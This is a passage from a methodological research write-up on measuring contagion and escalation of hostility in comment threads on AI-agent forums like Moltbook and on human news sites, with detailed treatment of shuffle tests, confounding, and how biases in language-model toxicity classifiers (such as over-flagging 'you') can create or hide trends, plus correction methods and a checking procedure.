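Each level closes three quarters of the remaining distance to this point, so a thread that starts at 2 percent rises to 5.5 percent, then 6.4, and on toward 6.7. Contagion is equally strong in both threads, but one becomes calmer and the other more hostile. Contagion raises the settling point. Without it, hostile parents would also draw only 5 percent hostile replies, and the share would settle at 5 percent. In this example, then, a risk ratio of 6 adds less than two percentage points in the long run. Contagion has to be much stronger to cause serious escalation. If hostile parents drew 90 percent hostile replies, the settling point would be 33 percent.

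The assumption that all comments receive equally many replies may be false on Moltbook, where Ben chaabane and colleagues found that negative posts receive 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. Suppose hostile comments draw three times as many replies as others, while the rates in the matrix stay the same. When 10 percent of comments are hostile, replies to them now make up 25 percent of the next level, and the hostile share there is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 5% = 11.25 percent. It then continues to rise until it settles at 12.5 percent. The risk ratio is still 6, but hostility now rises with depth instead of falling. The ratio alone therefore can't show the direction of the trend, which also depends on the hostile share at the start of the thread and how many replies each kind of comment attracts.

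### The hostile share of a whole thread

The thread size slope ignores the order of comments altogether. For each thread t, let sₜ be the share of its comments that are hostile and xₜ the base-2 logarithm of its number of comments. Then

size slope = 100 × Σ(xₜ − x̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

Because of the logarithm, this is the change in percentage points each time a thread doubles in size. Each thread counts once, so a comment in a thread of two has far more weight than one in a thread of 200.

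A positive slope means that larger threads are more hostile, but not that they became more hostile as they grew. A quarrel in the first two comments may have attracted more commenters. To reduce this problem, Saveski and colleagues grouped conversations by the number of toxic tweets among their first ten replies, then tried to predict which conversations in each group would become more toxic than the group's median. This comes much closer to measuring escalation, because conversations in the same group differ in their number of toxic tweets only after the tenth reply.

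The same caution applies to the depth of a thread, meaning the depth of its deepest comment. Saveski and colleagues report that toxic conversations have deeper reply trees. This finding describes entire threads and would be true even if all the toxic tweets were near the top. Deeper threads also tend to be larger, with a correlation of about 0.5 in their data, so depth may only be a proxy for size.

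The share of threads with at least one hostile comment should not be used to compare threads of different sizes, because larger threads have more chances to contain one. If every comment independently has a 5 percent chance of being hostile, this share is about 10 percent for threads of two comments and 64 percent for threads of 20.

### Shuffled parents

A shuffle test checks whether hostile replies follow hostile parents more often than they would by chance. The researcher keeps all the labels but reassigns the replies to parents at random, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If n of N pairs have a hostile parent and K have a hostile reply, hostile parents get nK/N hostile replies on average after shuffling. With the invented matrix and 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of which have a hostile parent, 750 replies are hostile. Shuffling would leave about 75 of them under hostile parents,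 compared with the actual 300.

This excess shows that hostility in parents and replies is related, but not why. Suppose parents have no influence on replies, and a sample contains 1,000 pairs from calm threads, where 5 percent of both parents and replies are hostile, and 1,000 pairs from heated threads, where 20 percent are. Of the 250 hostile parents, 200 are in heated threads, so 17 percent of the replies to hostile parents are hostile, compared with 11.9 percent of the replies to other parents. The risk ratio is 1.43 without any contagion. The same happens if the two groups are shallow and deep comments, because a parent and its reply are always at neighboring depths. Escalation from any cause can therefore look like contagion.

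Shuffling replies across the whole forum breaks the link between parent and reply, but it also mixes calm threads with heated ones. In the example, 12.5 percent of replies to hostile parents would be hostile after the shuffle, so the observed 17 percent would look like contagion. If the researcher shuffles replies only within the same thread, and preferably at the same depth, the shuffled figure is also 17 percent and the false excess disappears.

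Ben chaabane and colleagues ran two shuffles of this kind on Moltbook, one of reply labels and one of parents. In both, the share of replies to negative parents that were also negative fell from 29.7 percent to just under 20. Judging by their formula, they shuffled labels across the whole site, so the ten-point excess is an upper estimate of what the parent's sentiment adds beyond topic. How much of it would remain after a shuffle within threads is unknown. In the news comments Yue and Vance studied, differences between articles accounted for 36 percent of the logarithm of the reply risk ratio.

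With enough data, a shuffle test will also detect effects too small to matter. Yue and Vance found a slope of only 0.15 points per doubling of thread size, yet it was 6.7 standard deviations away from the shuffled values. An effect's size and uncertainty are more informative than whether it passes the test.

### Uncertainty when comments come in clusters

Ordinary formulas for uncertainty treat every comment as a separate piece of evidence. Comments in one thread have a topic and often several participants in common, so the twentieth comment in a quarrel adds much less information than the first comment in a new thread. For the average of a label, the variance grows by a factor of about

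1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of comments per thread and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two comments in the same thread. Take 10,000 comments in 500 threads of 20, with a correlation of 0.1. The factor is 2.9, so these comments are worth about 3,400 independent ones, and the correct margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as the naive one.

Slopes and risk ratios have no equally simple factor, but resampling works for all of them. The researcher draws 500 threads at random from the original 500, allowing the same thread to be drawn more than once, calculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The range of the middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval. Yue and Vance resample whole articles, since threads under one article also resemble each other.

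Ben Chaabane and colleagues calculate standard errors with a formula that treats replies as independent. They find that replies to negative parents are neutral more often than negative by 23.7 percentage points, which is 159 standard errors from zero. The true margin of error must be wider, but even if the effective number of replies were a hundred times smaller, the difference would still be 16 standard errors from zero. Their main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the formula, though a finding that hostility changes with depth by a few tenths of a point might.

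A second problem is that messages cluster by author. This matters more on agent forums than on most human ones, because a single agent can write thousands of similar messages. Resampling threads doesn't solve it, since the same agent may appear in hundreds of threads. One can use standard errors that allow for clustering by both thread and author, or resample authors as well and report the wider interval. It also helps to recalculate the results without the most active accounts. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies after negative parents dropped by about six percentage points, which suggests that a fairly small group of accounts noticeably influences the figure.

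### Depth, order of arrival and elapsed time

In a single unbroken chain, every deeper comment is also later, both in the order of arrival and by the clock. No statistic can separate the three there. Threads with branches make it possible, because a comment at depth 1 may arrive a day after a comment at depth 6. A within-thread regression can then include both depth and time:

yᵢ = αₜ + β × depthᵢ + γ × log(1 + hours since the postᵢ) + error

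αₜ is the thread's own baseline, and β, multiplied by 100, is the depth slope for comments in the same thread that appeared equally long after the post.

Whether depth, order of arrival or elapsed time matters depends on what an agent reads before it replies. If it reads only the parent comment, or only the chain above the parent, depth is the natural measure. If it reads the latest comments from the whole thread, order of arrival may be more relevant. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) found an effect of order in comments on CNN's website. When readers had flagged exactly one of the first four comments as abusive, the fifth was more likely to be flagged if the abusive comment came directly before it than if it came first. Elapsed time also matters because the forum changes. If Moltbook edits its instruction files while a thread is still active, the later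 comments, which will tend to be the deeper ones, come from agents with different instructions.

### Shared topics and like-minded repliers

Shuffling within threads removes the effect of a topic the whole thread shares, but hostile agents may still be choosing to answer each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, but they may also have become friends because they both enjoy thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing. The second explanation is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, and the third is an example of shared surroundings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both as nearly universal obstacles to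 measuring contagion in social networks.

On an agent forum, the hidden similarity could be an owner's instruction to be combative. Suppose agents with this instruction write more hostile comments and also prefer to answer each other. If a parent comment is hostile, its author is more likely to have the instruction, and so is the replier, which makes a hostile reply more likely. The parent's label then predicts the reply's label even if the replier would have been just as rude to anyone else.

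Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data alone cannot separate this from influence when the trait behind it is unobserved. Knowing that the parent came first doesn't help, because the owner's instruction came before both messages. Controlling for each participant's earlier behavior doesn't help either, nor does assuming that all the relationships are linear. Researchers have to observe either the traits that affect how an agent writes or those that affect whom it answers. On Moltbook the owners' prompts are private, so outside researchers can do neither. A laboratory that runs its own agents is in a better position because it can store everything an agent reads before replying, which nobody can do for a person.

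The problem will be more serious in some forums than in others. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* found that toxic agents on Chirper.ai tended only weakly to follow other toxic agents. The tendency measured 0.064 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete separation, compared with 0.125 in a human network. This is mildly reassuring, although following an account isn't the same as replying to it.

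Even without complete observations, researchers can rule out some explanations other than contagion. Author controls compare an agent's replies to hostile parent posts with the same agent's replies to other parent posts. This accounts for a permanent instruction to be combative, but not for a temporary one, such as an owner telling the agent to pick fights for one afternoon.

Topic controls compare replies about the same subject. Cheng and colleagues first paired CNN discussions that had the same topic, day of the week and number of comments, where only one discussion began with a flagged comment. Matching on the number of comments is questionable, because a hostile first comment may affect how long a discussion becomes. Because articles on the same topic can differ in how inflammatory they are, Cheng and colleagues also compared the replies below two top-level comments on the same article,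 one flagged and one not. This holds the article constant but doesn't control for which readers choose to join each branch.

Another option is to compare the parent comment with one that could not have influenced the reply. Shalizi and Thomas mention a study that added a third person who resembled the others but could not have affected the outcome. On a forum, the equivalent could be a comment posted in another branch after the reply. If replies are also hostile more often when this later comment is hostile, the likely cause is topic or like-mindedness, unless the later author had read the reply. The link between hostile parents and hostile replies is then evidence of contagion only to the extent that it is stronger than the link with later comments.

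### Experiments with the opening comments

The cleanest solution is to choose at random which threads receive a hostile comment, so that neither the topic nor the agents a thread attracts can explain why later comments differ.

Cheng and colleagues did this with 667 people, who discussed an article about the 2016 Democratic primaries. The first three comments were either troll posts or harmless ones, and the researchers also varied the participants' mood by giving them an easy or a hard quiz beforehand. Because one early outburst can change a whole discussion, they ran 32 separate discussions, eight for each combination of opening and mood. Troll openings raised the odds that a participant's comment was a troll post by 68 percent, but a comment's position in the discussion had no significant effect. These results are evidence of contagion but not of escalation. However, position in a discussion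 isn't quite the same as reply depth, and the researchers could easily have missed a small slope with only 791 comments.

With AI agents, researchers can also run the same thread twice. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took 200 posts from a politics forum on Reddit and had agents based on GPT-4o mini reply to each one in a short chain. They told the first agent to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. They kept the post, the order of the agents, the neutral instructions of all later agents and the random seed the same. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1.

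When the later agents could read the whole thread, their messages averaged a toxicity score of 0.27 after a hostile first reply and less than 0.001 after a constructive one. That is strong evidence of contagion, at least for this model. But the final message of the hostile runs averaged only 0.14, about half the average for all later messages, so toxicity was declining by the end of the chain. When each agent could read only its parent, the hostile first reply raised the average by 0.17, and the final message scored 0.017. This rapid fading resembles the settling-point calculation, in which only the parent matters and each level removes most of the initial difference. Toxicity faded more slowly when agents could read the whole thread, probably because the original insult stayed in view.

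## How classifier errors can create or hide a trend with depth

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. But labelers make mistakes, and how those mistakes affect the measured trend depends on where in a thread they fall. If a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless comments at every reply level, it makes the forum look more toxic than it is, but it doesn't make threads look as if they get worse. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless comments near the top and 10 percent five levels down, threads will seem to escalate even if they stay equally polite throughout.

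Yue and Vance tested whether today's labelers do this. They used Civil Comments, an archive of English comments under news articles, and rebuilt its threads, which gave them 1,251,487 comments in 270,967 threads. Crowd workers had already rated each comment, usually four workers per comment. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, which makes 7.6 percent of the comments toxic. They then labeled the comments with seven language models and seven text classifiers. Each classifier ran at its usual threshold and again at one that flags as many comments as the human raters did, so there are 14 classifier settings. (Five of the language models labeled only a sample of about 60,000 comments.)

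With the human labels, toxicity falls slightly with reply depth, by 0.12 percentage points per level. With labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, it rises by 0.93 points per level. That rise adds up to 4.7 points over five levels, which is a lot on a forum where 7.6 percent of comments are toxic. The within-thread slope is also negative with the human labels (−0.18) and positive with Haiku's (+0.50), so the disagreement doesn't come from which threads grow deep. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 does worse, with a slope of +1.24 in the smaller sample, compared with −0.16 for the human labels.

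Collecting more comments does not help, because a larger sample only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. Yue and Vance drew many samples and checked whether each set of labels gave a significant rise, a significant fall or neither. Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels in 70 percent of the samples of 10,000 comments and in all of the samples of 100,000.

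### The word "you"

The cause was second-person words. Haiku flagged the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12.1 percent of those without a second-person word and 50.9 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, also makes more mistakes on comments with many second-person words, but the error rate rises only from 5.9 to 10 percent.

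Deep replies usually address the person they answer, so second-person words become more common with depth. In Civil Comments, 23 percent of non-toxic top-level comments contain such a word, compared with 61 percent of non-toxic comments six or more levels down. A labeler that reacts to "you" will flag deep comments more often, whatever their tone. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's false positives no longer rose with depth.

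Comments that say "you" may also contain more questions and disagreement, so this comparison alone does not show that the word itself matters. To test this, Yue and Vance took all 24,116 comments in the smaller sample that contained a second-person word, replaced those words with "they", "them" or "their" by a fixed rule, and had Haiku label the originals and the edited versions in one shuffled batch. The gap between Haiku's slope and the human slope shrank by two thirds, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. Within threads, it disappeared. For Sonnet, the edit removed 73 percent of the gap overall and 83 percent within threads.

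The fixed rule produces some broken English, such as "I bet them're wrong", which might affect the labels. As a check, Sonnet paraphrased a smaller set of comments twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person. Among harmless replies at least two levels down, Haiku flagged 26.7 percent of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1 percent of those in the third person. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless deep replies raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8 to 14.6 percent.

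The crowd workers may have been too lenient. None of them called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, for example, though it is hard to read as friendly. But leniency creates a false trend only if it increases with depth, and there is little sign of that. Ratings from a separate group, who had seen the parent comment, also fell slightly with depth. And Haiku's flag rate rose just as steeply with the number of second-person words among comments that received no votes for toxicity, insult or anything similar. It flagged 8.3 percent of those with no second-person word and 42.9 percent of those with four or more. This is good evidence against Haiku's trend, even if Haiku is right about some individual comments.

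The objection is stronger for conflict. Conflict requires a target who takes part in the thread, so "you" is legitimate evidence of it, and a labeler that ignored the word would be worse. But a labeler can still give the word too much weight. When Yue and Vance asked Haiku to find personal attacks on Wikipedia talk pages, it wrongly flagged comments with "you" 7.8 percentage points more often than comments without the word.

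### Three sources of error in a slope

Yue and Vance prove a formula that splits the error in any depth slope into three parts. Let TPR be the labeler's true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate, both taken over the whole data set. Then

labeler's slope − human slope = (TPR − FPR − 1) × human slope + F + T

The part with TPR and FPR comes from errors that occur at the same rates at every depth. If these were the only errors, the labeler's slope would be the human slope multiplied by TPR − FPR. For example, if a labeler finds 80 percent of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, a real rise of 1 point per level would appear as 0.75 points. Such errors hide part of a trend but cannot create one. They can reverse a trend only if the labeler flags harmless comments more often than toxic ones.

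F measures whether false positives become more common with depth, and T does the same for true positives. With yᵢ = 1 for a flagged comment and 0 for any other,

F = 100 × Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − FPR), summed over the non-toxic comments

T = 100 × Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − TPR), summed over the toxic comments

where wᵢ = (dᵢ − d̄) / Σ(dⱼ − d̄)² is the weight that the slope gives to a comment at depth dᵢ. The weight is positive for comments deeper than average and negative for the rest. If the labeler makes extra false positives deep in the threads, F is therefore positive. If it is better at recognizing toxic comments there, T is positive.

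In an example from the paper, 10 percent of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and each depth has the same number of comments. The labeler correctly flags 80 percent of the toxic comments at every depth. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the non-toxic comments at depth 0, and this rate rises by one percentage point per level to 11 percent at depth 6.

| Depth | Truly toxic | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | All flags |
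| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 × 80% = 8% | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.10 × 80% = 8% | 0.90 × 8% = 7.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.10 × 80% = 8% | 0.90 × 11% = 9.9% | 17.9% |

The labeler's output shows hostility rising by 0.9 points per level in threads where it is actually constant. The whole rise comes from F, since the human slope is zero and the true-positive rate is the same at every depth. Overall, the labeler agrees with the raters on 90.8 percent of comments, and chance agreement would be 77.84 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.908 − 0.7784) / (1 − 0.7784) = 0.58, which many researchers would accept.

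The same calculation for real labelers on Civil Comments gives these results, in points per level. The Haiku, Detoxify and IMSyPP rows use all comments, and the Sonnet row uses the smaller sample. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

| Labeler | Errors unrelated to depth | F | T | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku | +0.06 | +0.94 | +0.04 | +1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.08 | +1.27 | +0.05 | +1.40 |
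| Detoxify | +0.06 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| IMSyPP | +0.05 | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.68 |

IMSyPP is a hate-speech classifier trained on YouTube comments. At its usual setting, it wrongly flags a third of harmless comments, but this error becomes less frequent deeper in a thread. If a forum's toxicity actually rose by half a point per level, a drop in false flags of this size would make the measured toxicity fall.

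Classifier errors more often hide a trend by shrinking it. Yue and Vance also studied four collections of conversations in which the human labels show a clear rise within threads. They measured that rise using 62 combinations of collection and labeler setting. All 62 estimates were below the rise in the human labels, and five showed a fall.

### Context and better prompts

When Haiku labeled each comment with its parent instead of alone, the error in its slope among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the parent can help show whether "you" belongs to an attack or an ordinary answer. The error in Sonnet's slope hardly changed. For Qwen, a small open model, the error rose from almost zero to 0.72 points per level.

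Raters who had seen the parent comment called 1.2 percent of replies toxic, whereas the original raters had called 7.2 percent of the same replies toxic. Context had the opposite effect on Haiku, which went from flagging 22 percent of replies to flagging 31 percent. Among replies where either the reply or its parent had a second-person word, replacing "you" in both comments removed only a quarter of Haiku's error this time. The remaining error was concentrated in exchanges where both comments address someone. Haiku probably flags back-and-forth between two people as toxic even when they aren't quarreling.

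This is awkward for research on contempt, which has to show the labeler the parent and then measure the bias that comes with it.

Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone directly is not toxic by itself, and the error in the slope grew by 0.26 points. Letting the model reason at length before answering added 0.83 points. Eight worked examples raised agreement with the human labels from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the error by 0.29 points. Someone who chose the prompt with the best agreement would have picked one of the worse ones for measuring escalation.

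Asking for a score from 0 to 100 helped more. Haiku had chosen among four answers, from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and labeled 22 percent of comments toxic, about three times as many as the raters did. When the researchers asked for scores instead, using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and flagged only as many comments as the raters had, Haiku's error in the smaller sample fell from 1.19 to 0.39 points per level and Sonnet's from 1.40 to 0.49. Sonnet improved because it flagged fewer comments, while Haiku improved mostly because of the new question, since its error was only 0.51 points even with 20 percent of comments flagged. At the raters' flag rate, four of the five open models had errors between 0.18 and 0.26 points, and Gemma, a Google model, had none that Yue and Vance could detect. Haiku's labels still showed a rise of 0.23 points per level where the human labels showed a fall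 of 0.16.

### Older classifiers and the end of Perspective

The text classifiers, which are older and much smaller than the language models, mostly do better here. With Detoxify, the depth slope on Civil Comments is close to zero, and with the other classifiers toxicity stays flat or falls. Detoxify reacts to "you", but it makes few false positives to begin with, so the share it wrongly flags rises only from 2.6 percent with no second-person word to 8.4 percent with four or more. The effect on the slope depends on this increase in percentage points, not on the ratio between the two rates.

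Yue and Vance used Detoxify partly as a stand-in for Perspective, which supplied most earlier measurements of toxicity in human threads and no longer accepts new users. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will end the service after December 31, 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). If Perspective behaves like Detoxify, the bias toward "you" does not explain the older findings of escalation in human threads. But even if agents and people behaved identically, a language model used as the classifier could easily measure more escalation on Moltbook than Perspective did on Reddit.

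Comparisons of overall levels are no more reliable. Yue and Vance looked at 74 pairs of news sites whose shares of toxic comments clearly differ according to the human labels. Haiku put 16 of the pairs in the wrong order.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and concluded that its results were hard to compare even while it was running. Jigsaw retrained the model without assigning version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49 percent. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. This could matter a great deal for long comments by AI agents, because if their length changes with depth, so does the share of each comment that Perspective scores.

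A Perspective score also doesn't correspond to the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the texts were toxic, which is far from the mix on any real forum. The cutoff of 0.5 in the Chirper.ai study is therefore a convention, and a score above it doesn't mean that a text is more likely than not to be toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 existing data sets so that later researchers can compare new tools with Perspective. A Moltbook researcher could run a new labeler on some of these texts and compare the scores. That would connect the new measurements to the old ones for human writing, though it can't show how Perspective would have scored the agents' writing. Detoxify can partly replace Perspective because anyone can keep a fixed copy. But it was trained on data that Jigsaw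 released, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and according to its documentation, it treats swearing as toxic regardless of tone or intent.

### What errors do to the reply risk ratio

The reply risk ratio is more easily distorted by labeling errors than a slope, because both the parent and the reply must be labeled correctly. In the invented transition matrix from before, 30 percent of replies to hostile parents are hostile, compared with 5 percent of replies to other parents, a ratio of 6. Suppose 10 percent of parents are hostile and the labeler has a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, with no pattern in its errors.

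Out of 100 parents, the labeler flags 8 of the 10 hostile ones and 4.5 of the 90 others. Because of these false alarms, only 21 percent of the replies to flagged parents are truly hostile, compared with 5.6 percent of the replies to unflagged parents. The labeler has the same error rates on the replies, so it flags 20.8 percent of the replies to flagged parents and 9.2 percent of the replies to unflagged parents, and the measured ratio is 2.3 instead of 6.

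Random errors in the labels make weak links between parent and reply labels hard to interpret. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that toxic comments on Moltbook often appear under posts labeled safe or edgy, and concluded that commenters bring much of the toxicity. That may be true, but random label errors would produce the same pattern.

Human labels are noisy too. On Civil Comments, the reply risk ratio is 2.39 with the majority vote of all raters but 1.63 with a single rater. With unlimited raters, it would be about 2.8, as estimated from a statistical model of the raters. Two studies can therefore find different amounts of contagion just because one used more raters per comment.

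Automatic labelers can overestimate or underestimate contagion. Haiku's contagion ratio of 1.80 is below the human figure only because Haiku flags so many comments. If the raters' votes are used to flag the same number of comments, the human ratio falls to 1.60. Detoxify gives a ratio of 3.44 at a threshold of 0.6, and 12 of the 14 classifier settings give higher ratios than the human labels. One reason for the higher ratios is that the classifiers' false positives tend to occur in both a parent and its reply.

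Showing the parent distorts the ratio in another way. Raters who saw the parent produced a higher ratio (3.36) than raters who didn't (2.48), but Haiku's ratio on the same replies fell from 1.46 to 1.24 when the parent was included. Haiku seems to treat a toxic reply as milder when the parent is also toxic.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers usually check a labeler against human judgments on a few hundred items, as in *When Agents Talk*. This check estimates how many errors the labeler makes but not at which reply depths it makes them, which affects the depth slope.

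Yue and Vance calculated how far labeling errors could distort the slope. Suppose a labeler flags as many Civil Comments as the raters did and agrees with them at a kappa of 0.9, which is better than almost any labeler achieves. If all its errors fell in the worst possible places, the measured slope could be anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

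These are worst cases, and real labelers' errors aren't arranged to distort the trend as much as possible. In most of the data sets that Yue and Vance examined, labelers with a higher kappa had smaller errors in the slope, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the sign of a trend or produced a significant trend where the human labels had none. A high kappa is therefore some evidence that a labeler will measure the trend correctly, but kappa is a poor way to choose between language models. At the raters' flag rate, the two Claude models agreed with the human labels better than the five open models did but had the largest errors in the slope.

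The textbook correction for known error rates is to divide the measured slope by TPR − FPR. This undoes the shrinkage from errors unrelated to depth, but it magnifies the other errors. In the worked example, it turns the false rise of 0.9 points into 0.9 / (0.80 − 0.08) = 1.25 points. For Haiku on Civil Comments, it turns 0.93 into 2.02.

### Placebo slopes and correction with human labels

A direct test is to compute the labeler's depth slope using only comments that human raters judged non-toxic. Yue and Vance call this a placebo slope, because these comments contain no toxicity. In the worked example it is exactly 1 point per level. On Civil Comments it is 1.02 points for Haiku, 0.07 for Detoxify at the raters' flag rate, and 0.01 for a single human rater. The single-rater comparison is useful because some comments are borderline, and borderline comments could become more common with depth.

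A placebo slope close to zero rules out a false-positive rate that changes with depth, but the labeler could still miss more toxic comments at some depths than at others. Using the human labels to correct the estimate gives a more trustworthy slope.

In the worked example, the labeler flags 12.5 percent of comments at depth 0 and 17.9 percent at depth 6. If people label a random sample at each depth, they will find that the labeler's share is about 2.5 points too high at depth 0 and 7.9 points too high at depth 6. Subtracting each depth's excess gives 10 percent at both depths, which removes the false trend.

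The general formula does the same for single comments. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability that comment i is toxic, zᵢ its human label, wᵢ its weight in the slope, and πᵢ the probability with which the researcher chose it for human labeling. Then

corrected slope = 100 × [Σ wᵢpᵢ + Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ]

The left-hand sum covers all comments, and the right-hand sum covers only those with human labels. Dividing by πᵢ lets each labeled comment stand in for similar ones that nobody labeled, so a comment with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection counts a hundred times. If the prediction for each comment doesn't depend on its own human label, the right-hand sum equals, on average, the total error of the predictions. The corrected slope is then right on average even with a terrible labeler, though a better one makes the margin of error smaller.

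Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also describes its main strength as giving valid results from a model that may be wrong. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) added a setting that controls how much weight the predictions get, so that a useless labeler makes the results essentially no worse than using the human labels alone. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, for text labeled by language models. On 18 labeling tasks from social science, it had little bias, and its 95 percent intervals contained the right answer about 95 percent of the time. They note that the method depends on accurate human labels.

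Yue and Vance's own version, Threadsafe, differs mainly in which comments it sends to human raters. In their comparison, PPI++ and design-based supervised learning pick comments uniformly at random. Threadsafe starts with a small pilot sample and then picks the rest in four rounds, favoring comments that have a large weight in the slope and whose labels are hard to predict. For a depth slope, these are mostly comments far from the average depth.

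| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals, 250 labels | Lowest coverage in any test | Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | – |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 times as wide |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 times as wide |

The widths are for 1,000 to 8,000 human labels. The advantage is probably smaller than this comparison suggests for someone who only wants a depth slope, because PPI++ falls short mainly on the thread size slope, where a few comments in small threads have most of the influence. The researchers also tuned Threadsafe on the same data sets they tested it on, although with mostly different labelers. Still, using human labels where they affect the answer most is sensible with any of these methods.

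With 1,000 human labels, Threadsafe's typical margin of error on Civil Comments was ±0.54 points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise. With 8,000 labels it was ±0.16 points, still too wide to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend.

Checking the reply risk ratio takes more labels. Raters have to label both the parent and the reply, because labels for unconnected comments give almost no information about how often one toxic comment follows another. On news comments, Threadsafe usually needed at least 8,000 labels to detect a labeler's error in the ratio, and in several cases even 16,000 were too few.

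### Applying this to text by AI agents

The error formula and the correction with human labels are arithmetic, so they apply to Moltbook as well as to news comments. But the size and direction of a labeler's bias depend on the model and the texts it labels. The Civil Comments results are therefore a reason to check for bias on Moltbook, but they can't be used to estimate it.

On news comments, Haiku wrongly flags comments with a second-person word 16.9 points more often than those without one, and the share of harmless comments with such a word is 38 points higher deep in the threads than at the top. Multiplying these two differences gives a rough estimate of the false rise that the "you" bias creates from top to bottom, about 6.4 points. If agents begin nearly every reply with something like "your point about memory", the share may be high at every level. An increase from 70 to 75 percent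 would then add less than one point, even with an equally biased labeler.

Only one of Yue and Vance's data sets, a collection of conversations between crowd workers and chatbots, includes text by machines. Most of the harmless messages there address the other party at every stage of the conversation, and Haiku didn't flag those with "you" more often than the others. The share of unacceptable messages rose by 1.02 points per turn according to the human labels, but by only 0.52 according to Haiku, which was given the same question and the previous message. If agent threads resemble these conversations, a language model might hide escalation on Moltbook rather than create a false trend.

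These results don't cover the labelers that most Moltbook studies use. The only commercial language models compared were Claude models, while Jiang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues labeled Moltbook with OpenAI models. All the comments were in English. Agent text may also contain other triggers that vary with depth. For example, a labeler for stance toward humans could score comments as more hostile because they contain the word "human" or technical phrases such as "kill the process". If those words become rarer as a thread moves away from the post's topic, the labels could falsely suggest that agents are warming toward humans.

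### A checking procedure for a Moltbook study

The following procedure would catch the errors described here in a study of whether conflict rises between depth 1 and depth 5 on Moltbook.

1. Write down the definition of conflict, the statistic (here, the within-thread slope) and the rules for human raters before looking at any results. Three raters should label each comment, with the parent in view, because conflict depends on whom a message is aimed at. The number of raters and what they see are part of the definition and should not change halfway.

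2. Remove mass-produced spam and label all remaining comments with a model whose weights are public, so that others can run the same version later. Save the prompt and the model's score for each comment, not just a yes or no.

3. For each depth, calculate the average comment length and the share of comments that contain "you", "human" or any other word that might trigger the labeler. This costs nothing and shows which biases could matter.

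4. Draw a random sample for the human raters, with equally many comments from each level, and record every comment's chance of selection. A simple random sample would consist almost entirely of comments at depth 1. If 5 percent of comments contain conflict, 1,000 human labels spread over five levels give a margin of error of roughly one point per level before any help from the labeler, and 4,000 give about half a point. Clustering within threads makes both margins somewhat wider.

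5. Compare the automatic labels with the human ones separately at each depth. Calculate the placebo slope from the comments that the raters found free of conflict, and compare it with the placebo slope of one rater judged against the other two. Check as well whether the true-positive rate changes with depth, though there may be too few hostile comments to say much.

6. Take a few hundred harmless comments that contain "you", rewrite them in the third person, and label both versions with the same model. If the flags change, use the size of the change to judge how much of the placebo slope this one word explains. The same test works for "human" in a study of stance.

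7. Calculate the corrected share of conflict at each depth and the corrected within-thread slope. Resample whole threads to get the intervals, and check how much the results depend on the most active accounts.

8. To measure contagion, draw a separate sample of parent-reply pairs and have people label both messages. Include more pairs with a flagged parent than chance would give, and weight the results accordingly, since a random sample would contain few hostile parents.

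9. Publish the labeler's original slope next to the corrected one. Report escalation only if the interval of the corrected slope lies entirely above zero. If it includes zero, give the largest rise that the data still allow.

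## What human threads on Reddit, Twitter and news sites show

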